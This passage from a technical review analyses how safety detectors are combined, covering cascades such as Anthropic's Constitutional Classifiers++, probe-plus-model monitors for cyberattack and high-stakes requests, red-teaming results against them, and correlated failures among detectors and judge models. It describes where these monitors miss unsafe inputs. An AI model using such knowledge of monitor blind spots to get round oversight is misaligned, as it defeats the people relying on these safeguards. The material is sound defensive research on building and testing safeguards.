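More recent work also finds that combinations do well on average without being best on every test set. In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Rakotoarivony (2025) multiplies several scores after adjusting the network's activations to separate familiar from unfamiliar images more widely. On ImageNet with the BiT network, the product had an average false-positive rate of 27.57% at a true-positive rate of 95%, 6% better than the best earlier method, and it came first on three of the four test sets. With a ViT network, it had the best average but came first on only one set and generally second or third on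 the others. Combining scores can therefore still help on modern networks, despite Dadalto and colleagues' result on the ViT-L-16, if one selects the scores carefully.

One factor in the product comes from disagreement between two classifications of the same image. Rakotoarivony classifies each image once from the network's output and once by finding the category whose average internal activations are closest to the image's. With the ViT, the two methods agreed on 90% of familiar images but on only 43% to 66% of unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between members is therefore evidence that an image is unfamiliar, and averaging their scores would hide it.

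Rakotoarivony also proves that a product of scores separates familiar from unfamiliar images at least as well as its best factor, with separation measured by the gap between the two groups' average scores. Multiplying every score by ten would widen that gap tenfold without catching any more unfamiliar images, so the experiments are the real evidence for using a product.

Several papers from 2026 question whether a rule should treat every input alike. *TriScore* argues that different inputs are abnormal in different ways, so it gives more weight to whichever score is most unusual for a given input. *Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises plain averaging for assuming that all detectors are equally reliable on every image. In its system, when the detectors disagree by more than a set amount, a vision-language model chooses among several fixed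 ways of merging their outputs.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* claims that any fixed weighting must underperform on at least one type of unfamiliar input, and proposes using the smallest p-value instead. The claim is plausible, but the smallest p-value has the same weakness, because it misses inputs that every member scores as only mildly suspicious. In Dadalto and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, it averaged 88.5 against 89.8 for Fisher's method and did better on only two of the eight datasets.

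*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) still uses fixed weights. It z-scores the outputs of an established detector and a new one, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5 respectively. The paper sets the 0.5 in advance to reflect greater trust in the established detector, and does not claim that it is optimal. Because the weight was never tuned on unfamiliar images, it cannot have overfitted to them.

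## Running detectors in sequence

All the rules described so far require an output from every member for every input. This takes a lot of computation when one member is a large language model, and much of that computation is unnecessary because most inputs are harmless and a detector that uses far less compute could recognise them. A cascade runs the less demanding detector on every input and uses its score to decide which inputs the more demanding one examines. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones (2001), whose *Rapid object detection using a boosted cascade of simple features* showed that a first layer requiring little computation could quickly reject most negative examples and leave the heavier computation for ambiguous ones.

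### Cost and the limit on detection

In the simplest cascade, the first detector scores every input and escalates those above a threshold. The second detector examines only the escalated inputs. The system blocks the inputs that the second detector flags and allows all others.

Every input incurs the first stage's cost, c₁, and a share e of inputs also incurs the second stage's cost, c₂. The average cost per input is therefore

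c₁ + e·c₂, where e = b·d₁ + (1 − b)·f₁.

Here b is the base rate, and d₁ and f₁ are the shares of unsafe and safe inputs that the first stage escalates. When unsafe inputs are rare, e is close to f₁, so the cost depends mainly on how many safe inputs the first stage escalates. The cascade is cheaper than running the second detector on everything if c₁ is less than (1 − e)·c₂.

Suppose detector A from the earlier example is the second stage. The first stage uses a tenth as much compute per input and escalates 98% of unsafe inputs and 10% of safe ones. Of the 10,000 inputs, 98 unsafe and 990 safe ones reach A, so e is 10.9%. The cascade uses 0.1 + 0.109 = 0.209 times as much compute as running A on every input.

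However, A never sees the other two unsafe inputs. The system blocks an unsafe input only if the first stage escalates it and the second flags it, so the detection rate is

D = d₁ · P(second stage flags | unsafe and escalated) ≤ d₁.

The first stage misses two of the 100 unsafe inputs, so even a perfect second stage would catch only 98. With A as the second stage, the cascade catches 90 if A would also have missed those two, and 88 if A would have caught both.

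The cascade applies the AND rule with less computation, so it can't raise more false alarms than A does alone. It may not raise many fewer, though, because A's 198 false alarms come from safe inputs that look dangerous, and the first stage will probably escalate most of these.

A false alarm in the first stage wastes only computing time, but an unsafe input that the first stage misses never reaches the later stages, so developers usually give the first stage a low threshold. This can add a lot of computation. If escalating 99.5% of unsafe inputs meant also escalating 30% of safe ones, the cascade would use 41% as much compute as running A on everything, instead of 21%. In a stack where any layer can block an input, other layers can still catch what one layer misses, but a false alarm from any layer blocks a safe input.

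### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built a cascade to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare it with three earlier systems. All of them use classifiers trained on synthetic examples that follow a "constitution", a written description of what the classifiers should block.

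The last-generation system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Its successor used a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. This classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. The third system was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The second stage used a newer model, Haiku 4.5, and the first used a model about a third of that size.

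In the final system, which the paper calls production-grade, a probe monitors all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic tested each system by paying people to attack it (red-teaming). The testers looked for a single method that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

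| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

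Anthropic replaced the first stage of its two-stage cascade because that stage was most of the cost. Running it on an input cost about a third as much as running the second stage, which examined about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the cascade therefore cost 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 times as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so making the second stage cheaper could have saved at most 23%.

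A probe, by contrast, takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

When the first stage uses almost no compute, the cascade's total compute is roughly what the second stage would use on all inputs, multiplied by the share escalated to it. On the table's scale, running the second stage on everything would use about 27.8/0.433 = 64, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. These figures also suggest that the cascade accounts for only part of the fortyfold saving over the exchange classifier. It reduced compute from about 64 to 3.5, a factor of 18, and the rest of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software.

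#### How the probe and the classifier work together

The probe reads every layer of the protected model at each token and updates its score as the model writes. Training it to score partial exchanges is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may have a harmless opening. If half of the exchanges with a particular opening later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to give that opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with little penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm.

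They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user conversations, then tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller classifier from the two-stage cascade and almost matched the larger one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system computes a final score:

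z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe puts the odds at 7 to 1 and the classifier puts them at 1 to 3, the logits are 1.95 and −1.10, and the final score is 0.58, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A system that blocked every score above zero would block this exchange unless the classifier were considerably more confident that it was safe. The probe therefore affects the result twice, first by determining which exchanges are escalated and then by contributing to their final score.

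On the stored exchanges, averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers, which takes more compute. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two external classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. The researchers conclude that the probe uses signals that the external classifiers miss.

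This is plausible, since the probe reads the protected model's internal activations and the classifiers read only text. However, the probe also used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the comparison didn't include an external classifier based on that model. Such a classifier might have been just as weakly correlated with the others. Rank correlation also covers the whole range of scores, while a detector's errors depend on which side of the threshold each score falls. Every exchange in the set was an attempt to get harmful information, so the result doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same ordinary conversations. Correlated errors limit how much any combination can reduce either misses or false alarms.

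Cunningham and colleagues also chose each pair's weights to minimise the number of harmful answers let through on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new data. The bias is probably small for the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well. The paper doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the final system's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but they are close to equal.

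#### How much the red-teaming shows

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk findings, but that rate is based on a single finding. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none about 48% of the time, so the results are little evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust. They fit better with the claim that it stayed about as robust while using an eighth of the compute.

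There is better evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps. The three systems that do so had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction slightly less than 5% of the time. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats findings as independent, and one skilled tester may produce several.

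The systems also protected different models. The previous-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4, and the final one protected Sonnet 4.5. A model that refuses more harmful requests by itself makes any safeguard look better. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model shouldn't affect their comparison of the first two systems much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The argument is weaker for the final system, because its probe depends on the activations of the model it protects.

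Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and increased the rewards for methods that worked on every question. The samples and rewards probably made testers more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

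No tester in the bounty programme found a method for getting detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. But experts outside the programme did find such methods for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's result for the final system therefore does not show that no such method exists.

The final system also does not have the lowest refusal rate. It refused 0.050% of production traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage cascade, or about 140 more refusals per million exchanges. The paper's introduction instead compares the final system's rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first version in 2025. The last-generation system in the table refused 0.073%, so the improvement over that system is much smaller.

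Anthropic also measured these rates over different periods, the final system's during a month-long trial on real traffic and the others' during their first week in use. None is strictly a false-alarm rate, because some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful.

### Two other cascades with probes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) and Kramár and colleagues also combine a probe with a language model, but they use different rules for escalation and the final decision.

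| | Cunningham and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Conversations where significant harm is possible | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Model the probe reads | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all layers | Llama-3.3-70B, one layer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one layer |
| Second stage | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | Various prompted or fine-tuned models | Prompted Gemini models |
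| Inputs escalated | Those with high probe scores | Those with probe scores nearest the median | Those between two thresholds |
| Decision on escalated inputs | Weighted average of both scores | Plain average of both scores | The language model's verdict |
| Decision on the rest | Pass | The probe's score | The probe's verdict |

#### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The examples included "high-stakes" situations, such as medical emergencies, and "low-stakes" ones, such as arguments about where to have dinner. They tested the probe on 6,461 examples from six other datasets, most of them written by people. GPT-4o also labelled these examples, and the researchers removed those it classed as ambiguous. Removing them makes the test easier than real traffic. Human annotators largely agreed with the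 remaining labels.

The probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed about a millionth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. But at a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%, it detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

In the cascade, the researchers rank all inputs by probe score, send the k% closest to the median to a language model, and average the two scores. Other inputs keep their probe score. They chose the median because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score near 0.5 didn't reliably indicate the most uncertain inputs. They also tried escalating the inputs with the highest or lowest scores, and using the higher of the two scores or the language model's score alone instead of the average, but the median and the average gave the most consistent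 results.

For most of the language models, the cascade did better than either member alone. Even some models that did worse than the probe on their own, such as a fine-tuned Gemma with 1 billion parameters, improved results when combined with it, which suggests that the models and the probe made different mistakes. A cascade in which a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters examined 40% of inputs did as well as the same Llama examining all of them alone.

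The results depended heavily on the second member. Averaging with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma that had only a prompt and no fine-tuning made the system much worse than the probe alone. At the other extreme, the cascade couldn't beat the best monitor, a prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters, though it came close at a fraction of the cost. (McKenzie and colleagues give that monitor an average AUROC of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of its lead over the probe is unclear.)

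Escalating scores near the median makes sense only because half of the test cases were high-stakes. If only 1% of inputs were unsafe, the median would fall among ordinary safe inputs, and most unsafe inputs would probably score in the top few percent. The cascade would then use nearly all of its budget on clearly harmless inputs. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this kind of routing in deployment, where the probe would be used to flag high-stakes conversations for further processing.

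#### Cyberattacks and Gemini

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model. An attack that scores at or below the lower threshold gets through, so the probe still limits how many attacks the system can detect.

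They trained the probe on 3,175 short prompts and conversations and tested it on several kinds of input that were rare or absent in training, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so that harmless text in a long document doesn't lower the score of a short harmful passage. Here is how the probe compares with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a fixed prompt asking it to detect attacks.

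| Test inputs | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm rate** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
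| Attacks from automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector is always better, which is a good reason to combine them. On the weighted error measure that Kramár and colleagues used to set thresholds, Flash scored 2.04%, while the probe scored 2.64% at less than one ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. In their results, another of their probes had an error of 2.50%, also higher than Flash's, although they write that it outperformed all the language models.

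To choose the two thresholds, one can start by sending every input to the language model, then let the probe take over inputs from either end of its ranking. Passing the k lowest-scoring prompts without running the language model changes the total error by L(k), and flagging the k highest-scoring ones changes it by R(k). The two choices don't affect each other, so the total change is the sum. At each step, one extends whichever end adds less error per language model call saved. The full method first smooths both curves so that this step-by-step choice gives the best result. Error can also fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone.

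A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone, and sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best points using the test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The large saving is well supported, since it follows from how rarely the cascade calls Flash, but the gain in accuracy may be due to chance.

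### Cascades of certified classifiers

Cascades can also break guarantees that hold for each classifier alone. Some image classifiers come with a verifier that certifies an output if it can prove that no change to the image up to a given size would alter that output. Developers have combined several such classifiers by running them in a fixed order and using the first certified output, or the last classifier's output if none can be certified. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificates are true.

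Suppose the first network can't certify its answer for an image of a road sign, but the second certifies "stop". The cascade outputs "stop" and reports that no small change to the image would alter this output. If the image is made slightly brighter, within the certified range, the first network may be able to certify "yield", so the cascade outputs "yield" without running the second network. The second network's certificate is still true, because that network would still output "stop", but it doesn't guarantee that the cascade will keep using that network.

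Mangal and colleagues tested existing cascades of two to seven networks by searching near each test image for one that got a different answer. One cascade for handwritten digits gave correct answers that it claimed were certified on 96.3% of test images. The search found a nearby image with a different answer for 88.7% of these. The cascade was right and the search failed on only 11.2% of the test set. The best single network in the cascade gave correct, certified answers on 95.5%.

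Mangal and colleagues write that cascades were almost always less robust than their best member, but their results show this in only 7 of 15 comparisons, all on images of digits. On small colour photographs, the cascades were more robust than their best member in all seven comparisons. In one, a search for changes that would fool the cascade failed on 57.2% of images, while the best single network had correct, certified answers on 50.3%. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, so the cascades' true figures may be lower.

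The flaw concerns proofs about individual members. A detection rate measured on the whole cascade already includes the effect of switching between members, although it holds only for inputs like those in the test.

For developers who need a proof, Mangal and colleagues offer a voting rule with a valid certificate. The system returns the most popular answer and certifies it only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Only networks without a certificate can change their answers after a small change to the image, so a certified answer would still win if all of them switched to the strongest rival. With three networks, two certified votes for "stop" are enough to certify that answer, however the third votes.

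In a hypothetical example, three networks that each give correct, certified answers on 50 of 100 images could reach 75 by voting if exactly two of them succeeded on each of those 75. Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data, because the networks have to succeed on different images but still overlap enough to outvote the uncertified members. Voting also requires running every network on every input, so it doesn't save computation as a cascade does.

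## When detectors fail on the same inputs

In the earlier example, the OR rule misses only 0.6 of 100 unsafe inputs if the errors of A, B and C are independent. Without that assumption, a developer needs to know both how often each detector fails and how often they fail together.

### The joint miss rate

Let X be 1 when the first detector misses an unsafe input and 0 when it catches it, and let Y record the same for the second. The averages of X and Y are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product XY is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The correlation r between X and Y is the average of XY minus p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no quantity are √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

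P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose detector A misses 10% of unsafe inputs and detector B misses 20%. The fraction that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.2 + r√(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.02 + 0.12r, where r is the correlation between their misses. If their misses are independent, r is 0 and 2 of every 100 unsafe inputs get past both detectors. If r is 0.5, 8 of every 100 do.

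The correlation between A and B can't exceed about 0.67. A misses only ten inputs, so the two can't jointly miss more than ten, and 0.02 + 0.12r reaches 0.10 when r is about 0.67. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore high for this pair, and it means that B also misses eight of the ten inputs that A misses. Two detectors can have a correlation of 1 only if their miss rates are equal.

False alarms have their own correlation, which may be quite different. The table shows the results for the 10,000 inputs if both correlations are 0.5. For comparison, A alone catches 90 unsafe inputs and raises 198 false alarms.

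| Rule for A and B | Correlation of errors | Unsafe inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 98 | 295 |
| OR | 0.5 | 92 | 226 |
| AND | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| AND | 0.5 | 78 | 71 |

Correlated misses hurt the OR rule, and correlated false alarms hurt the AND rule. The 2-of-3 vote, which raised only 5 false alarms earlier, would raise at least 71, because it flags everything that both A and B flag.

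Measuring the correlation takes a fair number of unsafe examples. With 100 of them, it is fairly easy to tell 2 joint misses from 8. With 30, the expected numbers of joint misses are 0.6 and 2.4, and random variation can easily hide the difference.

### Measures of diversity

Other measures of how differently two classifiers err all use the same four counts. For unsafe inputs, these are the number that both classifiers catch (a), that only the first catches (b), that only the second catches (c) and that both miss (d).

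- **Q-statistic:** (ad − bc)/(ad + bc). It is 0 when the errors are independent, positive when the two tend to miss the same inputs and negative when they tend to miss different ones.
- **Disagreement:** (b + c)/(a + b + c + d), the share of inputs that exactly one of the two catches.
- **Double fault:** d/(a + b + c + d), which is the joint miss rate.

For A and B, the measures take these values.

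| | Both catch | Only A catches | Only B catches | Both miss | Q | Disagreement | Double fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 26% | 2% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 78 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0.93 | 14% | 8% |
| Highest possible correlation | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Q reaches 1 when B catches nothing that A misses, even though the correlation is then only 0.67. Disagreement is harder to interpret. In the last row, A and B disagree on 10% of unsafe inputs, but B adds nothing to an OR rule because A catches every input they disagree on.

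None of these measures reliably predicts how well an ensemble of more than two detectors will do, because they only describe pairs. Suppose three detectors each miss 20 of 100 unsafe inputs, and each pair jointly misses 6. These numbers fix every pairwise measure, but not how many inputs a majority vote misses. If all three pairs miss the same six inputs, the vote misses 6. If each pair misses a different six, and no input is missed by all three detectors, the vote misses 18. The OR rule does better in the second case, where it misses none, than in the first, where it misses 6.

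In the first case, the correlation between each pair of detectors is positive (0.125), yet the vote misses fewer inputs than the 10.4 that independence would predict. The joint errors are concentrated on a few inputs that every detector misses, so the vote can correct the rest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, observed that when language models act as judges, the better voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or confined to a smaller group. A developer should therefore run a rule on labelled data to learn how well it performs. Diversity measures are more useful for finding out why a rule performs poorly.

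### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which teams write the same program without talking to each other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee argued in 1985 that the versions still won't fail independently, because some inputs are difficult for every team.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the argument in a form that also fits detectors. Let m₁(x) be the probability that the first detector misses an unsafe input x, and m₂(x) the probability for the second. Even if the two err independently on any given input, the joint miss rate over all unsafe inputs is

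average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂.

If the same inputs are difficult for both detectors, the covariance is positive and they fail together at a rate higher than the product of their separate miss rates.

The earlier example of plain and disguised prompts shows how large the effect can be. Plain prompts make up 90% of the total and disguised ones 10%. Each detector misses 5% of the plain prompts and 80% of the disguised ones, or 12.5% overall. If their errors were independent, two such detectors would both miss 1.6% of prompts. They actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.6%, about four times as many. Their errors have a correlation of 0.46, even though neither detector influences the other and the errors are independent within each kind of prompt.

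John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification without communicating. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A follow-up study traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometric calculations.

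This result undermines the usual argument for adding members, but it doesn't mean that errors are always positively correlated. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that programs built by deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independence predicts. For that to happen, the inputs that are hard for one method must be easy for the other, which makes the covariance negative.

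Suppose unsafe prompts come in two equally common kinds. A probe misses 2% of the first kind and 38% of the second, and a guard model misses 38% of the first and 2% of the second, so each misses 20% overall. Two detectors with the probe's profile would both miss 7.2% of unsafe prompts, and two detectors with 20% miss rates and independent misses would both miss 4%. The probe and the guard would both miss only 0.76%. To get this benefit, a developer has to find detectors that miss different kinds of prompts, and just training several detectors separately won't produce them.

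### Repeating the experiment with language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers can now repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment on a larger scale. Although programs differ from safety classifiers, these experiments are informative because researchers can easily verify every failure and vary one thing at a time.

Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

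The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but most of the failing programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the programming language or the tool did little to prevent this mistake. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both failed on some inputs, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

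Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. They tried every possible group of three and found that a majority vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The other programs failed on about 173 inputs on average.

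In 68% of the groups, the vote never failed. In the rest, it failed on about 416 inputs on average and at most 419. One would expect this pattern if many of the programs contained the same bug, since the vote fails whenever two of its three members have it. Of the 48 individual programs, 27 had no failures, so no vote could do better than the best single program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Then they asked how much of the improvement that independent failures would allow a majority vote actually delivers:

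effectiveness = (vote's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability under independence − members' average reliability).

Reliability here means the share of cases where a program, or a vote, passes every test for a problem. Voting among five programs raised it from 0.88 to 0.91. The effectiveness of these votes was 0.44, meaning they achieved less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.24. Using different languages or prompts made much less difference than using different models.

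In this experiment, programs written under different styles of prompt failed together almost exactly as often as programs written under the same one. This is the most useful result for safety classifiers, because it suggests that giving one language model three differently worded instructions may do little to reduce shared failures. That approach is appealing because it requires no extra training.

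A less diverse set can still be more reliable. Votes among five programs from one model reached 0.94 in absolute terms, compared with 0.91 for mixed sets, probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model sets. Replacing a good member with a worse one to add diversity can easily make the set less reliable overall.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise is an artefact of the number of tests, because the score equals the correlation multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The correlation itself rises only from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. Both correlations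 are high, though, and shared difficulty would predict an increase on edge cases.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

The same problem appears when several language models give their opinion on a text. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of r, the average of their verdicts is as noisy as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.25, for instance, even a thousand judges are worth fewer than four.

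| | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Most that any number of such judges could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges shared a habit of answering "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on those items but only a sixth of the correct labels. The formula and the warning about shared habits also apply to guard models, but the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over because the judges' task was not a safety task.

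Cheaper, specialised judges may also fail on the same inputs as general language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 items on which a specialised "decision model" was confidently wrong. General language models repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts on these items, compared with about 121 expected. This is a problem for any system that relies on a second model to catch the first one's confident mistakes.

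It is unclear whether the problem is getting worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes after allowing for chance. According to Ghanem, they found that errors become more correlated as capability rises, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The least correlated pair they describe, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an overlap score of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for a pair of weak models.

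The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different tasks and measures. Nogueira and colleagues also studied only programs that had already passed some tests. Neither study examined safety classifiers, so a developer can't assume that newer guards will err more alike or less alike than older ones.

Medical testing is closer to safety work because some wrong answers are much more dangerous than others. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Clinicians had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if someone acted on them. The researchers also tested four fixed ensembles of three models, each using a majority vote.

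The ensembles were less accurate than their best member and gave unsafe answers just as often. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, an error that voting cannot correct. When the models received passages retrieved from a radiology reference site, this rose to 6.5%, even though the average accuracy of the 34 models rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. All the models received the same passages, so a misleading passage could mislead every member, but an increase of 0.6 percentage points is too small to establish that this happened.

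The 34 models' answers also show directly that many models fail on the same questions. Without any supporting text, the models made high-risk errors on 12% of questions on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 models made such an error, so these questions, 7.5% of the test, account for at least a third of all high-risk errors. Adding another typical model to an ensemble would do little for these questions, because most models get them wrong.

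Asking one model repeatedly did not help much either. For most models, Wind and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question and used the most common one, which changed the average results by less than a percentage point. Repetition reduces random errors but does not correct mistakes that a model makes consistently.

Developers often try to get independent classifiers by buying them from different vendors. Ghanem considers this weak evidence of independence, because the vendors' models may share training data, descend from the same base model or have learned from the same teacher model. He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models were independent, and measuring this ratio again whenever either model changes. For A and B with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 4. Ghanem reports no measurements of his own, and his claim that vendor labels predict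 the ratio poorly is still a hypothesis.

### Panels that grade safety tests

Language models also grade the tests developers use to check whether a safeguard works. A judge model reads each response and decides whether the tested model complied with a harmful request or refused it. Many researchers use three judges and take the majority label. The judges' errors affect a published result instead of a single user's request, and they can make the worse of two systems score higher.

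If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Replacing one of them with an independent judge who is right only 60% of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to 83.2%, whereas replacing a lone judge in this way would lower accuracy from 80% to 60%. The panel loses this stability if two of the judges always agree, perhaps because they come from the same model family. The third judge then never affects the outcome, and the panel is only as accurate as either of the two that agree.

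*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) shows how much can depend on the panel of judges. People often retrain public language models for new tasks, which can weaken their refusals. Han and Takahashi built a small change to a model's weights that is meant to restore refusals, and graded the results by majority vote of three judge models with 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters.

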